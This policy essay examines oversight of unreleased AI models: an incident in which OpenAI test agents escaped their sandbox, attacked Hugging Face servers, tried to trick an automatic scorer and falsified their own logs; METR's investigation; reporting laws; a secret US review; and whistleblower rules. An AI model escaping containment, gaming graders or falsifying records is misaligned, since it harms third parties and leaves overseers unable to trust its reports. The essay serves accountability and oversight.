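During the attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not identify the model behind it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026). OpenAI found the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

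The decision of 27 June matters most. The staff who handled that alert knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to get around network limits. A week later, the leaders of incident response, who could have acted on this warning, did not know about the messages, so OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim. Stopping the run in June might have prevented the attack, but a repair in June might not have, because the agents found a new way out after the July repair.

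OpenAI also wrote that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* quotes a researcher, Küsters, who objects that recognising a known attack afterwards is much easier than picking it out in advance from ordinary activity. OpenAI's claim is hard to judge without the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and if a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 runs, staff would have 300 false alarms to check.

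Everything in the table before 11 July is based on OpenAI's own investigation. The report's list of key events does not show when any director learned of the problem, although the board's safety committee later reviewed the remedies.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could read the logs only on site. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

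The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the logs came from the final week.

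Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The logs showed that agents had found a way to generate the test's answers before they attacked Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. These findings corrected a common explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the goal was to steal the answers.

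The findings depended heavily on which logs OpenAI provided. On the first visit, the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to an agent in their transcripts. They could do so for only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

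OpenAI then provided about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators linked 99 to agents in the larger set. This check can show whether a lab has left out logs if investigators have a complete record of the messages. Here the record also came from OpenAI, and agents had gained administrator control of the relevant systems the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any important way but could not rule it out.

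The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own logs, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, but if the inquiry had ended after two days, they would have treated the logs as accurate.

### Using AI to read the logs

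Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each. Reading all 1,300 would take roughly 100 working years, so the investigators had no realistic alternative to using AI.

METR analyzed the incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, most of which METR had no time to check closely. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the summary might instead have made the act sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis,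 but said it might not have noticed if the model had.

These weaknesses matter more for judgements about motive than for counts, which the investigators could test against samples. It would be better to use a model from a different developer. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would expose OpenAI's methods, but investigators could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a sealed machine at the lab. That model might be less capable, so they could use it alongside OpenAI's and study the passages where the two disagreed.

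### The dispute over terms

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", or else a law forcing companies to accept inquiries into severe incidents. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, does not need an airline's consent to investigate.

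The terms were restrictive. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the agreement. It also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI said it limited the quotations, and removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, to protect its intellectual property.

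METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its text noted otherwise. It praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering questions, and Greenblatt (2026) called the exercise "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to examine more evidence, which a company trying to hide the agents' behaviour would be unlikely to do.

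METR also disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators next time, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its substantive claims. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it shows that the commenter had a point even though OpenAI cooperated.

The narrow scope probably did more damage than the redactions. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because agents first gained administrator access to the server that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but they left out the May sighting and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, and how the behaviour had developed in training.

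Outsiders examined what the agents did, but only OpenAI described what its staff did. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that an inquiry into the attack should answer. Several concern the company, such as whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it warned the people affected. For most of these, the public has only OpenAI's account. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR's questions did cover the agents' instructions, however.

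### Which reports the law required

No law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. The table shows the reporting deadline each rule would have set if it had applied, counting from either the 27 June alert or 20 July, when OpenAI connected the two incidents.

| Rule | Deadline | From 20 July | From 27 June | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | 15 days | 4 August | 12 July | The state said no |
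| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | 30 June | Not yet in force |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | 2 July | Probably not to the internal model |
| EU code, serious harm to property or rights | 15 days | 4 August | 12 July | Probably not to the internal model |

The only type of incident covered by California's law that could have applied to this attack is a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was unclear whether the attack met all the conditions for that type, which concern the deception itself, what the test was designed to provoke, and the risk of catastrophe.

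METR's findings in August strengthened the case on deception, because agents had falsified logs to make cheating look legitimate. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR rarely found attempts to deceive people. The test was designed to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the risk condition the hardest to meet. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents had just carried out a small one. The incident can defensibly be read as meeting the law's conditions or as falling short of them.

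California said that the attack did not reach its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed anything voluntarily. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risks might have mentioned the May or June warnings, but those summaries are confidential. New York will use the same definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline would not have changed whether the attack had to be reported.

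The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the EU's duties begin once a model is on the market, so they probably did not cover the internal model, which OpenAI never released. They might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. That model was on sale by late August, and if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU in July, regulators could argue that its part in the attack was reportable. OpenAI filed an EU report about a separate incident involving a German wiki, but no report on Hugging Face is publicly known.

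All the deadlines counted from 20 July fall after OpenAI's public admission, so the laws would not have brought the news out sooner. A report on the June alert could have reached officials before the break-in, but only under a rule that covered near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the duty to report on what officials would learn, for example from an unexpected safety failure or a sign of advanced hacking ability. A lab could send a short notice first and a full report once it had contained the problem. This broader duty would produce more reports of minor events, but OpenAI would have needed very little effort to write a few lines about agents escaping a test.

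OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. He opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

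A subpoena can reach evidence that METR's terms excluded, such as staff messages about the June decision. But this one came ten weeks after the admission, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible.

### Terms to settle in advance

OpenAI and METR had to agree on terms while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A lab and an investigator could instead sign a standing agreement long before an incident, when neither knows which terms will prove embarrassing.

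The agreement should specify who can start an inquiry. If only the lab can, it may wait until an incident becomes public, as this one did. A better trigger is a fact that leaves little room for judgement, such as an agent reaching a system that its test was supposed to keep it out of. Under that rule, an inquiry could have begun in late May. An organisation that the lab's models have attacked should also be able to start one. In this case, Hugging Face had more reason than anyone to want answers. After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may pause a test and who must be told about an incident, but its published plan does not specify when outsiders should be brought in.

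The scope should depend on the questions being investigated, not on fixed dates. Investigators should be able to trace a problem back to its first sign and ask why people acted as they did. That takes longer, whereas OpenAI's narrow scope allowed METR to publish within four weeks. The inquiry could therefore have two stages, with an early report on the models' behaviour and a later one on the company's decisions. US air-crash investigators do much the same, publishing a preliminary report after about a month and a final one a year or more later.

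A fixed number of days is a poor limit on an investigation, because nobody knows at the start how much evidence there is. The agreement could instead let investigators stay until a sample shows that they have, say, 95% of the relevant records. The 2026 inquiry would have failed that test on its first visit and passed it on its third.

Once an inquiry starts, the lab should immediately freeze the logs and messages, especially if those under investigation can edit them. If an outside party already held daily fingerprints of these records, investigators could also detect changes made before anyone noticed a problem. Investigators also need a way to run the model. OpenAI sensibly shut down and encrypted the internal model, but nobody outside the lab could then test whether it would behave the same way again. A sealed copy would allow such tests without putting the model back into use.

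Investigators' reports need the same protection as evaluators' reports, with a fixed publication date and a neutral expert to settle disputes over redactions. There should be no cap on the number of quotations, because a cap would apply regardless of what each one reveals. Competitors might use a large collection of a model's reasoning to train an imitation, but 100 short excerpts would hardly be enough. If some passages must stay secret, a regulator should still receive the full text.

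Labs may resist outside investigations because a frank report could help someone sue them. Air-crash investigators have faced the same problem. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in suits for damages but leaves the underlying facts available. A similar rule for AI incidents would give labs less reason to keep investigators out, and people harmed by a model could still use the logs in court.

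## Judging a government review that is itself secret

OpenAI and METR each published an account of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks. During the same summer, the US government set up its own review of the labs' strongest models but has published neither the rules nor any results. Officials see the models, and the participating companies have heard the rules. Everyone else must rely on an executive order, leaks and the records of a lawsuit.

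### What outsiders know

Federal testing was more open at first. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated models before release and told the public about their abilities. In May 2026 the department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that a White House directive had weakened CAISI.

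President Trump signed the order behind the new review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It also required them to build classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early use of a model to strengthen their defences.

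On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. The next day it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but it does not plan to publish the text. The last column of the table relies on unnamed people who described the framework to journalists. Many of them spoke to Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

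| | The June order | Leaked accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, in a nearly finished version |
| Who is in charge | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies run the review |
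| Secure handling | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Legal force | Voluntary; the order authorises no licensing requirement | Voluntary |
| Incidents before release | No provision | No process for reporting them publicly |

The last entry comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also reported that the companies were essentially relying on their memory of the framework. They had seen a draft and sent back changes before the White House presented the final version. A lab that wants to follow the framework may therefore be unable to check what it requires.

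Companies may also feel less free to refuse the review than "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The directive relied on export-control powers that the government had never used on access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit. The department first restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed list of partners, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. This episode gives labs a good reason to cooperate with a review they could legally decline.

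### Models never meant for release

The order lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so a lab could volunteer one that it never plans to release. But nothing prompts it to, because the 30-day review period is counted back from a planned release. The OpenAI model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no release date, so its review period would never have begun. Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April, so its review would have started no earlier than 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

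If officials want nearly finished versions, the review comes even later. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* makes a similar complaint that the framework seems to neglect harmful abilities that companies are still building or testing.

One reported rule could affect internal use. Nolan quotes Axios as reporting that, during the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", and takes this to mean the lab's own staff. If so, staff at a lab that submitted a new model every four months would have limited access to the newest one about a quarter of the time. The lab would also have a reason to keep its best model internal, because a model it never submitted would face no such limit.

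"Employees" could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when officials handle a developer's model. This reading seems likelier, because a lab's staff will usually have been using the model for weeks, and locking them out just before release would prevent little. The framework's text would presumably settle the question.

### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorised the review. Its lawyer described the replies under oath in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026). By 1 September, two agencies had not acknowledged the request, and the White House science office had asked her to paste it into an email because it could not accept attachments. Protect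 Democracy sued that day.

The science office released 132 pages in September, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

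Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of those records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority, takes up another seven. The other 46 pages are messages telling labs which trusted partners could use a model early.

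### The reasons for secrecy

The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In August an official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The October letter gave legal grounds: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of internal government discussions.

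The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the August remark, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official who made the remark may have been wrong. The internal discussions ground fits the draft order reasonably well, but it is much weaker for finished rules that officials had already presented to companies.

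The case for hiding the trusted partners' names is stronger. Publishing them would show thieves which organisations have a powerful model, and the government drew the names from the labs' confidential customer lists. These reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy better than the government has. The columnist argues that the review is mainly useful because it gives the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that any government would want to keep that private. This is a good reason to keep the test questions and some results secret. But the columnist also suspects that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide, in which case publishing the rules would reveal little.

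A judge could resolve much of this by reading the seven pages in private, which the Freedom of Information Act allows. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

### Companies that were not in the room

Smaller labs object that the largest companies helped write the rules and were then told the result, while their competitors must guess what is in them. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. Semafor also reported that companies without a briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

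Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework does not apply to them. Nolan found that some of these companies were unsure whether they could still submit a model and feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Others see an advantage, since an exempt company faces fewer obstacles while it tries to catch up. The exemption has little effect on hidden models, because outsiders can test an open-weight model once it is released.

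Selecting trusted partners could do more commercial harm, because early access to a strong model is valuable. Protect Democracy argues that, without published criteria, nobody can tell whether a company got access because it protects a power grid or because it has friends in government. There is no public evidence of favouritism, but even an honest official could not disprove it while the criteria are secret.

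### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks developers of frontier models for four layers of protection:

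1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and ensure that it does not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A committee of independent directors** that receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

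The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers unreleased models better than the June framework appears to. Its weakness is that the reports go only to the board. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or send them to the government, and the accord is only "morally binding", with no legal requirements. The signatories agreed only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

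Outsiders can still check whether a company has kept the agreement it signed. They can ask who its outside auditor is, whether the audit covers models that only staff use, which directors sit on the committee, and when the committee last received a report. Answering these questions would not help anyone steal a model. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors answer the first question for that company.

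In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief has the clearances and secure facilities the work needs, and could bring some order to it. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

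Intelligence agencies keep secrets by default, so putting one in charge of the review makes voluntary publication less likely. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to move the work to a civilian-led body, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

### What the UK publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it has told the public about its own failures. Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

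The institute admitted that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards, and that it did not fully understand why they had turned to real targets. It is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring. It also warned that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. Comparing the two models' totals fairly requires knowing how many tests each one took.

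The institute revealed misconduct by Mythos 5, a model that most people could not use because it was not on general sale. Its account named the lab, the model and the behaviour without revealing anything about how Anthropic had trained the model. If a similar accident happened during a US review, no rule would require anyone to tell the public, judging by the leaked accounts.

The US has published such findings before. In late 2024, CAISI, under an earlier name, and its British counterpart jointly released results from tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The British institute is an imperfect comparison because it is not a regulator and, like METR, needs to stay on good terms with the labs that give it early access. But it cannot switch off a company's product, as the Commerce Department did in June. A body with that power has more reason to publish its rules, because its mistakes do more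 harm.

### How to judge the review from outside

Outsiders can't repeat a classified test, but they can ask for evidence that the people running it are competent and fair.

If the government published its criteria, companies and courts could check its decisions against them. The government can describe what makes a model "covered" without revealing test questions. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU publishes its criteria for classifying AI risks. The exact American threshold may still need to stay secret, because a lab could train a model to score just below it.

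The criteria for trusted partners are easier to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for NIST to write them after public comment and base them on what an organisation does. The proposal cites as a warning a federal cyber-defence partnership founded in 2021, which never published clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology companies. Its own agency's advisers later said it should explain how to join.

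Counts are useful only in combination. Suppose the government announced that it had tested 20 models in a year and held back none. All 20 might have been safe, or the reviewers might never stop anything. It would help to know how many models the labs changed or delayed because of the tests, and how many caused a serious incident after passing. For internal deployment, the most useful count is the number of models that participating labs' staff used but the government never tested. Yearly totals across all labs would reveal little about any one company, although if a total were one, people would try to guess which company it was.

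An inspector with full access could check the figures and the decisions behind them. The NSA, the Treasury and the other main departments already have inspectors general, but each mostly sees its own organisation's files, and the White House's cyber office doesn't appear to have one. Congress would need to give one inspector technical staff and access to all the records.

The inspector could also test the reviewers. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Homeland Security Department's inspector general had got mock explosives and banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure alarmed even people who knew nothing about the screening equipment. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An inspector could slip ten such models into the review and publish how many the reviewers caught. Ten out of ten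 would be only moderately reassuring, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The government could publish a bad result, such as four misses, without revealing any test questions.

The proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would add a more routine check. The NSA now helps to write the tests and also decides which models meet the threshold. Under the proposal, government-funded research centres that already do classified work would run the tests, and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year. The centres could resist pressure from labs because they don't depend on AI companies for money, but their dependence on the Defense Department would make them less convincing judges of whether officials had treated a company unfairly.

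**Reports to legislators** matter because, according to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen the rules when the lawsuit began. Members should receive the full text, the reviewers' findings on models that labs use only internally, and permission to bring cleared technical staff. Congress has some leverage. The same order created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws, and the White House has said the clearinghouse depends on a law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information. Congress had extended that law only for short periods, so it could make the next extension conditional on seeing the rules.

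**Release dates** would keep a temporary reason for secrecy from leading to permanent secrecy. Protect Democracy argues that information about the review goes stale within weeks as new models come out. That makes publication urgent for anyone trying to influence the rules, but it also makes publishing after a short delay less harmful. The table lists suggested dates for each part of the review.

| Part of the review | Best reason for secrecy | What to publish, and when |
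|---|---|---|
| The framework | It may mention the classified threshold | The text now, without the threshold |
| Test questions | Labs could train models on them, and hostile states would learn what worries the US | The questions, when the agencies stop using them |
| Trusted partners | Thieves would learn who has the model | The criteria and the number of partners now; names when the model goes on general sale |
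| Results for a released model | Details of its abilities could help attackers | A summary at release; details after urgent repairs |
| Results for a model that stays internal | They reveal that the model exists | Yearly totals now; a summary after a year, unless the inspector agrees to a delay |

The last row needs a fixed date more than the others. Results for other models can come out when the lab releases those models, but a model that stays internal has no release date.

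## Learning about internal models from employees and investor filings

While the government keeps its findings secret, outsiders can still learn about internal models from employees, who see unreleased models at work, and from investor filings, in which companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their main risks. Both sources have revealed facts that officials did not publish, though neither exists to oversee AI.

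### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

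The agreement was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed quiet because they had no worries or because they had signed it. Their silence was therefore useless as evidence about OpenAI's models.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers these employees feared were not illegal.

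The signatories asked labs to drop non-disparagement terms and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted labs not to punish staff who went public after those routes failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets throughout.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 adopted part of this in 2025. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

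| | SB 53, in force | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal the technology |
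| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Federal regulators, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, a quick court order, and legal fees for an employee who wins | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who happens to find a dangerous ability while speeding up a training run may not qualify, because assessing risk is not part of the job. Contractors don't qualify either, nor would an unpaid tester like Nathan Labenz, who reported concerns about GPT-4 to an OpenAI director. An older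 California law does protect employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more companies than its reporting duties do, because they apply to every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million. A company like Safe Superintelligence may not have to send the state summaries of internal use, so a worried employee could be the state's only source of information about that use.

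Congress does not appear to have passed the federal bill. Sayidali and colleagues described the federal proposals as still pending in August 2026 and urged lawmakers to expand them.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work and did not resign, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken".

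Politicians reacted within days. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

The warnings, though, gave little evidence about unreleased models. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. An official could not have learned from the estimate what any hidden model could do. The staff who told Axios in November that some unreleased models might never be safe to sell did speak about such models directly, but they described no particular test or ability.

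This vagueness is partly due to the law. People who resign normally still owe their former employer confidentiality, so they can safely publish opinions but not test results. A regulator who reads such a resignation letter should therefore invite its author to a private interview.

### Reporting a danger without leaking a method

A worker who wants to report a dangerous ability can keep the lab's methods out of it by taking these steps in order:

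1. **Write down the result.** Record what the model did, when, who can use it and what permissions it has. Leave out the training recipe, the code and the prompts.
2. **See a lawyer.** A lawyer can say whether the worker qualifies for protection, and must keep the conversation confidential.
3. **Report inside the company.** SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.
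4. **Go to the state attorney general or a federal authority** if the lab does nothing. SB 53 doesn't require an internal report first, so a worker can start here if the danger is urgent or managers are the problem.
5. **Treat the press as a last resort.** SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and whatever they publish reaches competitors and spies too.

At Northmoor, the invented lab whose staff use the unreleased model N-7, an engineer's report to the attorney general might read:

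> Staff at Northmoor have used an unreleased model, N-7, since 9 February. In a test on 3 March, it worked for two hours without human help and took control of a copy of a hospital records system that had every current security update. About 60 people can use a version that does not refuse such requests. I reported this internally on 5 March, and on 6 April managers told me they planned no change. Northmoor promised in its published framework to tighten access after a result like this. The security team has the test log.

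An official could use the message to demand the log and question the security team. A competitor who stole it would learn that N-7 is good at hacking, but not how Northmoor trained it. The engineer should send details of the software flaws only to the software's maker, so that it can fix them.

The engineer says where the log is instead of attaching it, because copying company files could give Northmoor a legitimate reason to dismiss whoever did it. The sentence about the framework matters because a 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Building a model that can hack hospitals may not be illegal, but breaking a published framework violates SB 53. A worker who can't name a broken rule should be especially careful to leave out trade secrets.

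### Spies and grievances

Labs can object that these protections would shelter a spy, or an employee who is angry about a bad appraisal.

SB 53 largely answers the first worry because it protects disclosures only to listed recipients, so someone who sends training code to a foreign lab gets no protection. The federal bill would also help against spies by protecting staff who report weak security. The remaining danger is that a hostile state will hack the office that receives the reports, which is another reason to keep methods out of them.

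Reports motivated by grievances are hard to deal with. SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, so a knowing lie gets no protection. But an employee who expects to be dismissed could first make a genuine report to gain leverage. If the employee then shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A lab with good reasons for a dismissal can usually meet that standard only if it recorded them beforehand.

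The rule is strict because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions. SB 53's rule would probably not have helped her, since her concerns are unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

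An official can use a worker's report without determining the worker's motives. Someone with a grudge can still describe a real test, and the official can check the log to see whether it happened.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must publish a prospectus as part of a filing called an S-1. The prospectus must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. A 10% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company would clearly be material.

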